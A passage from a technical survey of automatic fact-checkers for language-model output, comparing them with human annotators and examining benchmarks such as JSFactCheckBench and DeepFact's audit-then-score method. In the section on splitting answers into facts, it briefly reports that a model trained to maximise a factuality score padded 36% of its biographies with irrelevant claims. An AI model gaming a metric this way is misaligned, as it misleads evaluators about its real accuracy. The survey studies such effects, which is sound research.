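Researchers have also compared VeriScore with people on whole sentences, which avoids disagreement over how to split them. In *Improving Factuality with Explicit Working Memory*, Chen, Li and colleagues (2024) had six annotators mark sentences as factual or not. Cohen's kappa between the annotators and VeriScore was 0.61 for one system's text and 0.65 for another's. These figures are based on 95 of the original 120 judgments, because the annotators could not decide on the other 25.

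### Three annotators and 786 facts

Zhao and colleagues built their own checker, BAFE, which first compares a fact with a Wikipedia page. If the page doesn't support the fact, BAFE rewrites the fact so that it makes sense on its own, runs one Google search and judges it again.

The test used 18 biographies written by Llama-3.1-8B, GPT-3.5 Turbo and GPT-4o, which contained 786 atomic facts. Three university students labeled every fact as supported or unsupported after 40 minutes of training and a trial round of 50 facts. They could search the whole internet. All three agreed on 685 facts, and Fleiss' kappa was 0.77. The majority label served as the reference.

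| Checker | Evidence | Agreement with majority | Facts labeled differently | Cost per answer | Time per answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| FActScore | One Wikipedia page | 70.0% | 236 | $0.02 | 0.7 min |
| SAFE | Five Google searches per fact | 84.5% | 122 | $0.49 | 28.7 min |
| BAFE | One Wikipedia page, then one Google search if needed | 89.3% | 84 | $0.07 | 7.2 min |

A program that answered "supported" every time would presumably have beaten FActScore's 70.0% agreement with the majority. Counted in pairs, as in Fleiss' kappa, the students agreed with each other 91.4% of the time. For kappa to be 0.77, chance agreement must have been about 63%, which means that about 76% of all the labels were the same, presumably "supported". A program that always gave that answer would have matched the majority on between 72% and 80% of the facts.

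FActScore may still have found most of the errors. If all 236 of its disagreements were supported facts that it failed to confirm, its kappa would be about 0.42, compared with zero for the program.

### Why the annotators' evidence matters

The students had the whole web, so they could confirm the fact about *The Devil's Advocate*. An annotator with only Flaherty's page would have to call it unsupported, and FActScore's label would then count as correct. Suppose an answer contains 100 facts. The subject's page supports 55, other sources support a further 20, and 25 are false. Two checkers that never make a mistake by their own rules would score as follows:

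| | Annotators use one page | Annotators use the whole web |
|---|---|---|
| Perfect one-page checker | 100% | 80% |
| Perfect web checker | 80% | 100% |

Which checker ranks first can depend on the annotators' instructions. BAFE suits the instructions its authors gave, because its second step can turn "unsupported" into "supported" but never the reverse. Zhao and colleagues did not have the facts relabeled under a one-page rule, so the size of the effect on their ranking is unknown.

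Limited evidence probably explains only part of FActScore's result. Min and colleagues took 30 facts about obscure people that their annotators had found no support for in Wikipedia, searched the rest of the web, and found support for three. At that rate, sources outside Wikipedia would account for only a small part of the 236 disagreements. The others presumably include facts found on other Wikipedia pages, as in the Flaherty case, and misjudgments by the language model.

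More searching doesn't always help. SAFE looked up whether the film *City of God* received four Academy Award nominations. Its searches kept returning the same snippet, which gave the film's total of 50 nominations for all awards, and SAFE rejected the correct figure. BAFE's single search also returned a Wikipedia snippet with the right number. SAFE and BAFE are only 38 facts apart, and all the facts come from 18 biographies, so a different set of people could narrow or widen the gap.

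SAFE's results differ in other tests. *MAD-Fact* (2025) cites 72% agreement between SAFE and crowdsourced annotators, with SAFE judged correct in 76 of 100 sampled disagreements. In *EAVer*, Zheng, Zheng and colleagues (2026) scored several checkers on a human-annotated benchmark. FActScore had a macro-F1 of 64.6%, ahead of SAFE at 62.1% and VeriScore at 60.9%, although it was the weakest checker in Zhao's test. One reason is that SAFE accepted 66% of the unsupported claims and FActScore only 47%, and such errors weigh heavily in macro-F1. Zheng and colleagues also scored only claims that resembled one on the human list, and few of FActScore's did.

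The choice of evidence can even affect scores more than the differences researchers want to measure. *Do Factuality Methods Make LLMs More Factual?* (Amatya, Setty and colleagues, 2026) compared five ways of training models to be more accurate. Changing the evidence source or the LLM judge moved the scores more than any of the training methods did.

### What the annotators disagreed about

Zhao and colleagues reviewed 50 facts on which the students had split. They put 24% down to mistakes. Min and colleagues had found a similar share, 21%, in their own data. Most of the other splits came from facts that careful people can label differently:

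- **Strictness (35%).** One biography said that Ramesses III established the stability of Egypt. He did defend the country against invaders, but its economy was under strain.
- **Subjective wording (26%).** Jonathan Haagensen had "showcased his appeal in the fashion industry", according to his biography. He once modelled at a fashion event.
- **Different readings (15%).** *City of Men* is the name of both a TV series and a film.

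Web access also causes mistakes. The comedian Antonio Gasalla did receive a Konex Award, but his Wikipedia page doesn't mention it, and some students missed it because they didn't search specifically for it. When students can search the whole web, the label depends partly on how long each one keeps looking, whereas a one-page rule would have given all three the same text to check.

A majority vote works well for removing mistakes like this one. It helps less with the fact about Ramesses III, where a two-to-one vote mainly reflects whether two of the three students were lenient or strict. A checker that disagrees with the majority on such a fact is not clearly wrong.

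### Two students and a small model

Some researchers compare a model with individual people instead of a majority vote. In *Is Conformal Factuality for RAG-based LLMs Robust?*, Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026) wanted to use GPT-5 nano, a small OpenAI model, to label large numbers of facts. They sampled 200 claims from the FActScore data and had two graduate students label them independently.

| Pair | Agreement |
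|---|---|
| GPT-5 nano and student A | 76.5% |
| GPT-5 nano and student B | 77.0% |
| Student A and student B | 73.0% |

Chen and colleagues conclude that the model performs about as well as an individual annotator. With a few assumptions, the figures seem to show more than that. Suppose every claim is either true or false, both students are right with the same probability p, and their errors are independent, so that a mistake by one doesn't make a mistake by the other more likely. The students agree when both are right or both are wrong:

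p² + (1 − p)² = 0.73

The solution above one half is p = 0.84, so each student labels about 84% of the claims correctly. If the model is right with probability m, its agreement with a student, averaged over the two, is

pm + (1 − p)(1 − m) = 0.7675

which gives m = 0.89. The model seems to be more accurate than either of the people checking it. The result hardly depends on the students being equally good. Three agreement rates are enough to solve for three separate accuracies, which come to 83.6% for student A, 84.2% for student B and 89.4% for the model.

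The sample is small, however. The model's lead over the students' own agreement rate is seven or eight claims out of 200, and the 95% confidence interval for the 73% figure alone is about 67% to 79%.

The comparison also favors the model. The two students disagreed on 54 claims, and on each of these the model's yes-or-no label must match one of them. Each of these claims therefore adds half a match to the model's average agreement with the students, whichever label it gives. To average 73% agreement with the two students, the model needs to match them on only 82% of the claims on which they agree. It matched them on about 87% of those claims and contradicted both students on the other 20 or so.

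Independence of errors is the assumption most likely to fail. Suppose 10% of the claims mislead everyone, perhaps because a name on the Wikipedia page resembles the one in the claim, and errors on the rest are independent. The same agreement rates then give an accuracy of 73% for the students and 79% for the model. All three accuracy estimates are about ten points lower than under full independence, and nothing in the table would reveal the shared errors.

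Shared errors can also reverse the order. If the students were right whenever they agreed, and the model made the same mistake as the wrong student whenever they disagreed, the model would be right on 63% of the claims and the students on 86.5% on average. The agreement rates would still be exactly those in the table. This case is extreme, but a model and a hurried student could easily be misled by the same superficial resemblance.

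Raters who call most claims true without checking them can produce the same agreement figures. Two raters who ignored the evidence and called a random 84% of claims true would agree on 73% of them. A model that called a random 89% true would match each rater on about 77%. Chen and colleagues report percent agreement but not kappa or the share of "true" labels, so their figures can't rule this out. Models often do this. In Zheng's tests, the small model Qwen3-8B, working without search, accepted about 89% of unsupported claims.

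Better evidence would come from hidden test claims or from a human consensus. In *Peerify* (2026), automatic labels matched such a consensus on 90.3% of 300 claims. The students' training matters too. The same formula gives Zhao's annotators, who agreed 91.4% of the time, an accuracy of about 96% each, though "accuracy" is a loose term there because many of the facts are debatable.

### Where one fact ends and the next begins

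The raters in Zhao's and Chen's studies were given a list of facts, so they could not disagree about which facts belonged on it. In *Dissecting Atomic Facts* (Schmidt, Keim and Dennig, 2025), people wrote the lists themselves, using 13 German administrative documents from a public service website. Two annotators worked independently on three of the documents, and software paired up the facts that meant the same thing. Agreement remained highly variable even after several revisions of the guidelines.

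The annotators differed over conjunctions, conditions and repeated context. "The dog was brown and very tall" could be one fact or two. A rule such as "applicants over 18 who live in the state may apply online or by post" (an invented example) is harder to divide. One annotator might write a single fact, while another might write separate facts for online and postal applications, with or without repeating the age and residence conditions in each. Leaving out the conditions can make a fact false, but repeating them makes the facts long and repetitive. Language models also often merged separate facts or left out conditions. Only three documents were annotated twice, which is enough to show that annotators disagree but not how often.

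Min and colleagues' annotators also often revised the language model's facts, splitting them in 18% of cases and merging them in 34%. People seem to agree more readily when they only have to judge a ready-made list of facts. In *Can AI Agents Synthesize Scientific Conclusions in Health?* (2026), two experts assessed machine-made facts from 20 sentences, including whether each was complete, incomplete or a compound of several. They agreed on 70.0% to 95.7% of the judgments, depending on the question.

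How a checker divides a text into claims affects the text's score even if everyone agrees on what is true. *TriQua* (Liu, Thoma and Rettinger, 2026) uses the example of a text that says France is in Europe and, as of 2026, has 64.5 million people, not counting its overseas departments. VeriScore splits this into two claims, one for the location and one for the population with its date and exclusion. RefChecker splits it into four, because it separates the date and the exclusion from the number. If only the year were wrong, VeriScore would give the text 50% and RefChecker 75%.

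Liu and colleagues' own checker keeps the date and the exclusion attached to the population figure but scores each part separately, so it would also give 75%. On 157 biographies by ChatGPT, its scores had a correlation of about 0.9 with the human scores and differed from them by about 8 percentage points on average, compared with about 9 for VeriScore. The finer scoring therefore brought a small gain.

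How an answer is split into facts matters even more when some of the facts are irrelevant. Zhao and colleagues left SAFE's relevance check out of BAFE because they saw no completely irrelevant statements in the answers, and because earlier research had found that the check discards relevant facts. But without this check, a fact-checker gives credit for any true statement. Amatya and colleagues found that a model trained to maximise a score of this kind put irrelevant claims in 36% of its biographies. When they filtered such claims out, precision fell by 4 to 15 percentage points for every model that answered at length.

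## A Japanese benchmark that records how each human label was made

The students in Zhao's study could search the whole web, so their labels depended partly on how long each of them searched. Niwa, Yamada and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking the Evaluation of LLM Fact-Checkers*, removed that source of variation by giving every annotator of JSFactCheckBench, a Japanese benchmark, the same stored web pages. They also recorded the date on which each label holds.

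The benchmark starts from 85 questions about misleading posts, such as whether dairy cows live longer on pasture than in a barn. The questions come from JSocialFact, a dataset that Nakazato, Onishi and colleagues built from posts on X and Community Notes, the corrections X users write for misleading posts. Eleven language models wrote 170 answers, two per question, and a language model split them into 1,913 usable claims.

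Three native Japanese speakers from a professional annotation company labeled every claim as "supported", "refuted", "not enough information" or "unevaluable". The last label covers value judgments and statements such as "I cannot provide detailed information". Scoring excludes those claims, which leaves 1,738. For "supported" and "refuted", the annotators also copied out the passage that determined the label. The work took 294 hours and cost about $14,600, or $7.50 per claim.

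### The date, the question and the sources

Each label has to be correct as of a date called the reference time. Niwa and colleagues set it to the day they collected the evidence, unless the claim specifies a time. For the cow question it was 15 February 2026, according to the dataset's card, *JSFactCheckBench Dataset Terms of Use*. The answers to 46% of the questions can change, for example when a law is amended or a court case ends.

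Labels without a date become outdated. In *When Benchmarks Age*, Jiang, Chang and colleagues (2025) found that a question set from 2023 still listed China as the most populous country, although India has overtaken it. They estimated that 24% to 64% of the time-sensitive answers in five popular question sets were out of date by July 2025. They found the current answers with an automatic search, which was right in about 90% of the cases they checked by hand, so search errors account for some of the apparent ageing.

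A late reference time also makes a claim easier to check than it was when people first shared it. In *No Hindsight for LLM Fact-Checkers*, Lu and Setiawan (2026) found that including evidence published after the claim raised a model's accuracy on English-language claims from 78.2% to 84.4%. They attribute about half of that gain to hindsight, and the rest arose because removing the later pages left little evidence for many claims. The questions in JSFactCheckBench date from 2024 or earlier, so its annotators and models had the benefit of hindsight too.

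Annotators also recorded how important each claim was to the question. If the question is "What is the capital of Japan?", then "It is Tokyo" is a main claim because it answers the question by itself. "It became the capital in 1869" is a sub claim because it adds related information, and "Osaka is famous for its food culture" is irrelevant.

A score that weights all claims equally can barely change when the most important claim is wrong. In *All Claims Are Equal, but Some Claims Are More Equal Than Others*, Wanner, Azzopardi and colleagues (2025) had a language model falsify the key information in otherwise normal answers, for example by changing Geronimo's tribe from Apache to Sioux. For questions with a single answer, the average FActScore fell only from 83% to 77%, because each answer contained about 22 claims. Among the claims a language model had marked as vital, the supported share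 fell from 73% to 49%. Niwa and colleagues instead used human judgments of importance and applied them to unedited answers.

The third control is a list of 1,397 permitted web domains, including government, university and company sites, members of Japan's newspaper association, and sites that Wikipedia cites. Niwa and colleagues excluded two fact-checking sites to make it harder to copy a published verdict. A language model wrote one search query per claim, and the annotators saw up to ten permitted pages from the results. Other researchers have blocked known bad sites instead, which lets through any site they haven't thought to block.

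A page on a permitted domain isn't necessarily reliable. Company sites under .co.jp supplied 172 of the 667 pages that the annotators relied on, and a company may not be a neutral source on its own products. The search also left out PDF files, a common format for official reports, because long documents would have taken too much time to read. "Not enough information" therefore means that the pages found didn't settle the claim, though a longer search might have.

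### How three labels become one

When the annotators disagreed, Niwa and colleagues gave "supported" and "refuted" priority over "not enough information". One annotator who found a deciding passage could therefore outvote two who didn't, because the find shows that the evidence exists and the other two may have overlooked it.

The cow question is a case where this rule could help. One model answered that cows raised on pasture may live longer than cows kept in barns, and the final label is "supported". The evidence is a sentence on a government domain reporting that grazing lengthens cows' lives. If only one of the three annotators had noticed that sentence, a majority vote would have produced "not enough information", and the rule would have changed the label to "supported".

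If all three had read the sentence and two had objected that it might not apply to dairy cows, the rule would still give "supported", even though nobody had overlooked anything and the majority had a reason for doubt.

How much the rule helps depends on which of these situations is more common. Suppose each annotator overlooks an existing passage 30% of the time, and treats an inconclusive passage as decisive 10% of the time, independently of the others. These rates are invented, but they show the trade-off:

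| | Wrong label under the rule | Wrong label under majority vote |
|---|---|---|
| A deciding passage exists | 2.7% | 21.6% |
| No passage settles the claim | 27.1% | 2.8% |

When a deciding passage exists, the rule gives a wrong label only if all three annotators miss it, which has a probability of 0.3³, or about 3%. When no such passage exists, one hasty reading is enough to produce a wrong label, and the probability rises to 1 − 0.9³, or about 27%.

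Annotators may often overlook evidence. For *FEVER* (2018), Thorne, Vlachos and colleagues had annotators search Wikipedia for evidence on claims. The annotators found 72% of the sentences that experts found when given no suggested time limit. However, many of the missing sentences were redundant. For "Akshay Kumar is an actor", an expert added 34 sentences, mostly from lists of his films, when one would have been enough.

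Other evidence suggests that annotators disagree about how to interpret what they have read. In *Evidence-based Verification for Real World Information Needs* (2021), Thorne, Glockner and colleagues showed several annotators the same section of a Wikipedia article, usually about ten sentences long. Of the disagreements they counted, 83% were between "neutral" and one of the other two labels. With so little text to read, many of these disagreements were probably about interpretation. Under FEVER's guidelines, for example, a sentence calling Shakira a Colombian singer is not enough to refute the claim "Shakira is Canadian", because people can have two citizenships. If one of three annotators forgot this guideline, that annotator's label would override the other two under the Japanese rule.

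Thorne, Glockner and colleagues combined their labels with MACE, a statistical model that estimates how reliable each annotator is. MACE might suit the Japanese data, since all three annotators labeled every claim. But the public dataset contains only the combined label for each claim, so other researchers can't test how much the rule for combining labels affected the final labels.

Under the guidelines, annotators should label a claim that something did not happen "supported" if none of the pages mentions it happening. One example is a claim that Japan's weather agency had made no announcement of extreme heat starting in April 2024. Yet the dataset card lists 48 claims of this kind under "not enough information". If the reported scores use those labels, a model that followed the guidelines would lose up to 2.8 percentage points of accuracy. The four best models are within half a point of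 each other, so which labels are used could change their order.

### Relabeling fifty claims

As a check, Niwa and colleagues had people label 50 of the claims again. The new labels matched the originals for 47 of them (94%), with a 95% confidence interval of about 84% to 98%.

The test was easier than the original job because the relabelers were given the deciding passage first and did not have to search for it. Searching is a large part of the difficulty. In a pilot of *Factcheck-Bench*, an earlier benchmark, Wang, Gangi Reddy and colleagues (2023) had two annotators work on each of ten examples and found it hard to get them to agree, especially on splitting up the text, collecting evidence and deciding what the evidence showed.

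Annotators can still agree fairly well when they have to search for evidence. FEVER's annotators had to search, and they reached a Fleiss' kappa of 0.68, close to the 0.7 reported for a simpler task in which people received the evidence. But FEVER's annotators started from the relevant Wikipedia page, and the claims were short statements that other annotators had written for the dataset.

The passage can also steer relabelers towards the original answer. Thorne, Glockner and colleagues found that 15% of their claims were supported by one section and refuted by another. For example, a claim that the legal drinking age is 18 is true in the UK and false in the United States. A relabeler who sees only the British passage will choose "supported" and so agree with whoever picked it, even though the American passage refutes the claim.

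The 94% figure therefore shows that the labels usually follow from their passages. A second team starting from the ten pages might still choose different passages and reach different labels. The check also can't work the same way for "not enough information" labels, because they have no deciding passage to hand over.

### What the six models scored

Niwa and colleagues tested four open Japanese models with 8 to 12 billion parameters, which is small by current standards, and two commercial models that their makers have since replaced. The table gives macro-F1 for each form of evidence. In the last column, the prompt also included the reference time, the original question and the full answer the claim came from.

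| Model | No evidence | Deciding passage | Longer extract from the same page | Extracts from up to ten pages | Deciding passage, with date, question and full answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-Swallow | 0.44 | 0.69 | 0.57 | 0.46 | 0.35 |
| Qwen3-Swallow | 0.46 | 0.70 | 0.67 | 0.62 | 0.35 |
| LLM-jp-4 | 0.49 | 0.75 | 0.67 | 0.62 | 0.37 |
| Mistral-Nemo-Ja | 0.49 | 0.72 | 0.63 | 0.58 | 0.33 |
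| GPT-5.1 | 0.55 | 0.77 | 0.70 | 0.70 | 0.71 |
| Sonnet 5 | 0.60 | 0.75 | 0.72 | 0.71 | 0.75 |

The models score between 0.69 and 0.77 when given the deciding passage, and between 0.46 and 0.71 when they have to find it among the pages. Nearly all of them score lower when they have to read a longer extract, but only the open models drop much further when they also have to choose between pages. The ten short extracts are together about as long as the single long one, so the extra drop comes from choosing the source rather than from the amount of reading.

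Some of that loss may come from a missing clue. The dataset stores no passage for "not enough information" claims, so their evidence field may have been empty in the two single-page tests, and a model could then give the right answer just because it had nothing to read. *Evidence Absence Is Not Evidence Insufficiency* (Qiu, Han and Huang, 2026) reports that models trained on examples with empty evidence fields recognised an empty field perfectly but never recognised related evidence that was insufficient. However, a 7-billion-parameter model without this training did almost as well on related evidence (F1 0.79) as on empty fields (F1 0.85). Niwa and colleagues did no such training either, so the effect on their scores is probably small.

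Real searches are harder than the ten-page test, in which one extract always contains the deciding passage if there is one. Pavlíček, Kotyrba and colleagues (2026), in *Where Do Fact-Checking Errors Arise?*, used a model of 9 billion parameters to check 293 claims, first against small collections built from the annotators' own evidence and then against full ones, including 20.8 million passages from Wikipedia. Accuracy was 17 to 29 percentage points lower with the full collections. The open Japanese models are about the same size and would probably also do worse with a real search.

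Stating the reference time in the prompt changed macro-F1 by at most 0.063, and sometimes lowered it. Adding the question and the surrounding answer lowered the open models' scores far more. When given the deciding passage, LLM-jp-4 labeled 54% of claims "supported" without this context and 93% with it, even though the prompt told it to judge only the claim and not to treat agreement with the answer as evidence. The open models scored between 0.33 and 0.37, while a program that labels everything "supported" can't score above 0.33. The human annotators also read the full answer, which may have swayed them a little, although they had to back a "supported" label with a passage.

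All six models were less accurate on main claims than on sub claims, by 4 to 12 percentage points when they had the long extract. The difference was statistically significant for three of them. Overall accuracy mostly reflects the sub claims, because there are 1,142 of them and only 460 main claims. Sonnet 5 had the highest overall accuracy, at 74.6% compared with 74.1% for GPT-5.1, but GPT-5.1 did better on the main claims, at 70.7% compared with 67.0%.

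The mix of labels is nearly the same in both groups, so it doesn't explain the gap. Main claims are often about the rumour itself, and sources on it may be harder to interpret. That would make these claims harder for the annotators too, so some of the models' apparent errors on them may come from wrong reference labels.

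## When the checker and the human label disagree: the DeepFact study

When a checker contradicts a reference label, most researchers count it as the checker's error, even though the label may be wrong. Huang, Ribeiro and colleagues (2026) measured how often specialists get such labels wrong and let checkers contest them in *DeepFact*. They studied deep research reports, which are long documents with citations that AI agents write after searching the literature.

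These reports are harder to check than biographies. One report can contain hundreds of claims, and a single claim can take hours to check because the evidence is scattered across technical papers. In a pilot, annotators who specialised in one area of language-model research were slower and made more errors on reports about another. Second annotators often deferred to the first, which raised agreement without making the labels more accurate. Huang and colleagues therefore measured accuracy directly, using hidden test claims whose answers they already knew.

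### Building the hidden test claims

The specialists were doctoral students in fields such as control theory and public health, each with a first-author paper on the subject. Each wrote six research questions, and three AI systems produced reports on them. Each specialist chose three reports to check, one from each system. The test set has 15 reports, which implies only five specialists.

Huang and colleagues picked about 40 sentences from each report, favoring those that mattered most to its argument and those an automatic checker had marked as doubtful. A sentence counted as supported only if sources backed every part of it. About a quarter of the sentences were hidden test claims, with four unsupported claims planned for every supported one.

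To make an unsupported claim, the researchers took a real sentence and introduced an error. They only had to confirm that the change made the sentence wrong, which is much easier than researching a claim from scratch. They copied the kinds of error they had seen in real reports, which arise at three stages of research:

- Collection errors come from gathering evidence badly. One sentence in a report on antibiotic resistance credited two papers with a finding each. The test version swapped the papers.
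- Analysis errors misread the evidence. "About one" resistance gene per 1,000 bacterial cells became one in every 300.
- Generalisation errors stretch a finding too far. A study of 245 Duolingo learners had linked grit to better listening scores, along with motivation and age. The test version called grit the primary factor and said the other two had little influence.

For the supported claims, the researchers chose sentences with a citation and narrow content, such as one statistic. A language model and then a person checked that the cited source backed each sentence. About a month after the main work, the specialists saw how the researchers had made the test claims and agreed with 99.3% of the answers.

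### What the 60.8% measures

The specialists knew that there were hidden tests and that their full pay depended on passing them. They reported high confidence but were right on only 60.8% of the test claims (87 of 143).

The specialists' accuracy was lower than the 83.9% a rater would have scored by calling every claim unsupported, since the test set contains 120 altered claims and 23 supported ones. Their main error was accepting altered claims. They caught at least 64 of the 120, if they accepted every supported claim, and at most 87, if they accepted none, so their detection rate was between 53% and 73%.

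Specialists' accuracy on ordinary sentences could be much higher than 60.8%. Without the altered claims, 27% of the sentences in the test set are unsupported. A specialist who caught 53% of the errors and accepted every supported sentence would label 87% of such a set correctly (0.27 × 0.53 + 0.73). The 60.8% figure is good evidence that specialists miss errors, but not that 39% of their labels on real sentences are wrong.

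The specialists also had little time for each sentence. The project took more than 400 expert hours, and the first round took up 65.5% of the time spent on the test set. Even if all 400 hours had gone to the test set, the specialists would have had about 25 minutes per sentence in that round.

### Audit, then score

Huang and colleagues concluded that a benchmark's labels should be open to revision. Their procedure, audit-then-score, starts from the specialists' own labels and works as follows:

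1. A checker gives a verdict on every sentence.
2. Where its verdict differs from the current label, it submits the verdict with its reasons and evidence.
3. An auditor, here the specialist, compares these reasons with those behind the current label, and changes the label only if the checker's case is stronger.
4. The accepted changes produce a new version of the benchmark, and the researchers score the checker's original verdicts against it.

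Huang and colleagues ran three audit rounds with progressively stronger checkers, and each later round started from the labels revised in the one before. All the checkers were based on OpenAI models that are now out of date. SmolAgents is a general-purpose agent. DeepFact-Eval, the team's own checker, searches for documents and then generates detailed follow-up questions about each one.

| Round | Checker | Sentences needing expert work | Share of expert time | Accuracy of labels on hidden test claims |
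|---|---|---|---|---|
| Initial labels | None | 621 | 65.5% | 60.8% |
| Audit 1 | SmolAgents with GPT-4.1 | 361 | 21.1% | 80.4% |
| Audit 2 | DeepFact-Eval with GPT-4.1 | 247 | 7.7% | 85.3% |
| Audit 3 | DeepFact-Eval with GPT-5 | 182 | 5.7% | 90.9% |

The three audits together took about half as much time as the initial labeling. Auditing a random three-quarters of the disputes would have been almost as accurate, reaching 89.5% after the third round, but auditing a quarter would have reached only 76.2%.

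Huang and colleagues also break down what happened to the 143 test claims in the first audit. The counts below follow from their percentages.

| Specialist at first | Checker | Specialist after the audit | Test claims | Share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Right | Right | Right | 64 | 44.8% |
| Wrong | Right | Right | 32 | 22.4% |
| Right | Wrong | Right | 19 | 13.3% |
| Wrong | Wrong | Wrong | 16 | 11.2% |
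| Wrong | Right | Wrong | 8 | 5.6% |
| Right | Wrong | Wrong | 4 | 2.8% |

The specialists and the checker disagreed on 63 claims. The specialists changed their minds in 32 of the 40 cases where the checker was right and in 4 of the 23 where it was wrong. They did better than if they had simply trusted the checker, which was right on 72.7% of the test claims. Judging a dispute with both sides' reasons available seems to be easier than finding the evidence alone.

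### The errors that nobody disputes

The specialist and the checker agreed on 80 test claims, and both were wrong on 16 of them. The audit covered only disagreements, so it didn't correct these errors, which make up more than half of the 28 left after the first audit.

Shared errors also distort the checker's score. Suppose a benchmark has 100 claims that are either true or false. The reference labels are wrong on 15, the checker is wrong on 15, and five of these errors are the same. A reviewer who never makes mistakes then settles every disagreement:

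| Claims | Reference label | Checker | Checker's mark before review | Checker's mark after review |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 75 | Right | Right | Correct | Correct |
| 10 | Wrong | Right | Incorrect | Correct |
| 10 | Right | Wrong | Incorrect | Incorrect |
| 5 | Wrong | Wrong | Correct | Correct |
| **Checker's score** | | | **80%** | **90%** |

The checker's true accuracy is 85%. It scored 80% before the review and 90% afterwards. The second score is too high because the reviewer never looked at the five claims that the checker and the human label both got wrong. Reviewing all 100 claims would have brought the score to 85%.

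A review of this kind can't lower the checker's score, because every disagreement already counts against the checker. Even if the reviewer tossed a coin over each of the 20 disputes, the score would rise to about 90%, and on average 15 of the labels would still be wrong. A higher score after the review is therefore weak evidence that the old labels were bad, and its significance depends on how the reviewers decided each dispute.

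Medical researchers face this problem when they compare a new diagnostic test with an imperfect older one. Rechecking only the cases where the two tests disagree is called discrepant resolution. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) advises against it in its *Statistical Guidance on Reporting Results from Studies Evaluating Diagnostic Tests* (2007). *Diagnostic test evaluation methodology*, a systematic review, reports that experts typically don't recommend it because the estimates are biased. The FDA instead recommends settling the disagreements with a reliable method and applying that method to at least some of the cases where the tests agree.

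In the invented example, a random sample of 20 of the 80 undisputed claims would include at least one shared error about 77% of the time, and a sample of 40 would do so about 97% of the time. The hidden test claims in DeepFact serve a similar purpose. They revealed the 16 shared errors, but they can only reveal the kinds of shared error that the researchers planted.

Language models can also agree on a wrong label. In *Do You Need a Frontier Model as a Citation Verifier?* (2026), six models labeled whether citations supported the claims attached to them. A person decided the 378 cases on which the models disagreed, but did not review the cases on which all six agreed. Individual models matched the person on whether the source supported the claim in just 43% to 67% of those 378 cases.

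The FDA also warns against judging a test by a standard that the test helped to produce. DeepFact-Eval raised objections in two of the three audits that shaped the final labels, then scored 83.4% against those labels with GPT-4.1 and 87.2% with GPT-5. SAFE and VeriScore, which check atomic facts and had no chance to contest any labels, scored 55.9% and 52.5%. They are probably weak here anyway, since always answering "supported" would have scored about 61%, judging by the published precision and recall. The hidden test claims, whose answers don't change, are better evidence for DeepFact-Eval, and none of the rival checkers beat it on those.

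### Whether the checker's reasons sway the auditor

An auditor who reads a fluent explanation before deciding may give it too much weight, a tendency known as anchoring. To guard against this, Huang and colleagues did not tell the specialists how good each checker was, and warned them that both the checkers' verdicts and their own could be wrong. From the second audit onwards, they also required specialists to write their own reasons when they changed a label.

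The researchers also tried a stricter rule that changed a label only if an AI auditor agreed with the specialist. It raised accuracy by about two points in the second audit and lowered it by less than one point, a single test claim, in the third.

About a month later, the specialists labeled the ordinary sentences again and gave the same answer 92.7% of the time. But they could see all the checkers' verdicts and reasons, so the same explanation could have swayed them twice. The study also lacks a comparison group of specialists who rechecked their work without a checker, so some of the gain may come from spending more time on the sentences.

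The mix of test claims is another problem, because 84% of them are unsupported and specialists would score higher merely by becoming more suspicious. Their final score of 90.9% could mean anything from catching every altered claim but wrongly rejecting 13 of the 23 supported ones, to accepting every supported claim but missing 13 altered ones. If real errors are as easy to catch as planted ones, accuracy on a mixture with 27% unsupported sentences would be 59% in the first case and 97% in the second. The true figure is probably nearer 97%, given how often the specialists resisted the checker when it was wrong, but confirming this would require separate scores for supported and altered claims.

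The supported test claims may also have been easier for the checkers than for people, because each had already passed a language model's check.

Huang and colleagues plan to let AI agents do most of the future auditing. In their trials, an agent that audited another agent's verdicts was more accurate than the agent it audited. However, a strong agent auditing a weak one did about as well as a weak agent auditing a strong one, which suggests that auditors are limited by the evidence in front of them. To keep the benchmark from drifting towards the habits of particular checkers, the researchers will monitor the labels with hidden test claims and bring specialists back once more than 5% of the verdicts have changed. They will also number each version so that others can tell which labels a score refers to.

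*Fixing FOLIO and MALLS* (2026), a revision of two datasets that pair sentences with logical formulas, uses a different safeguard. Its annotators corrected the labels without seeing any output from the models under evaluation. This rules out anchoring on those models, but the annotators also miss any evidence the models have found. In DeepFact, such evidence was the main reason the specialists improved.

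### Old benchmarks under review

Huang and colleagues also ran DeepFact-Eval on three existing benchmarks and reviewed the cases in which it disagreed with the labels.

SciFact pairs scientific claims with abstracts of research papers. The checker matched 159 of 188 labels, or 84.6%. Reviewers first judged that the abstract did not support the label in 12 of the 29 disagreements. For the other 17, experts compared the two explanations without knowing which was the checker's. They favored the checker on four and the original label on six, and could not decide on seven. Huang and colleagues applied the checker's share of the decided cases, four in ten, to all 17, which credited it with about seven. They also credited it with the 12 cases where the abstract did not support the label, bringing its total to 178 of 188, or 94.7%.

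That estimate is generous. An abstract can fail to support its label without proving the opposite verdict, and in the cases they could decide, the experts agreed with the old label more often than with the checker. If the checker got credit only for the four disputes the experts decided in its favor, its score would be 86.7%.

The disputed labels also have different kinds of problem. SciFact labels the claim "CHEK2 is not associated with breast cancer" as true. The abstract found no convincing link for common variants of the gene, but it also reported a higher rate of cancer among carriers of a rare variant, so the claim is too broad to be labeled true. Another claim says that ADHD drugs do not increase the risk of serious cardiovascular events. The cited study supported it, but research with longer follow-up has since found a modest increase in cardiovascular disease. That label was reasonable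 when the annotators wrote it but is now outdated, which is why the Japanese benchmark attaches a date to every label.

On Factcheck-Bench, the checker disagreed with 36 of 200 labels. The researchers reviewed these disputes themselves, without seeing the labels or the checker's verdicts, and its estimated accuracy rose from 82.0% to 93.0%. They attributed 32 of the 36 disputes to noise in the labels. Crediting the checker for all 32 would give 98%, while the published 93.0% corresponds to crediting it for 22. Some of the disputed claims have no clear answer, such as the one calling China's Olympic success since the 1980s "remarkable".

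The third benchmark, ExpertQA, produced the most disputes, 90 out of 200. Fourteen of the disputed sentences made no checkable claim; one, for example, only advised the user to narrow down a question. Experts relabeled 30 of the remaining 76 without seeing either verdict and agreed with the checker on 28. This is the strongest result for the checker, because the relabeling was blind and the agreement was so high. But the experts were allowed to use language models, so they may have made the same mistakes as the checker.

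### Label errors before and after DeepFact

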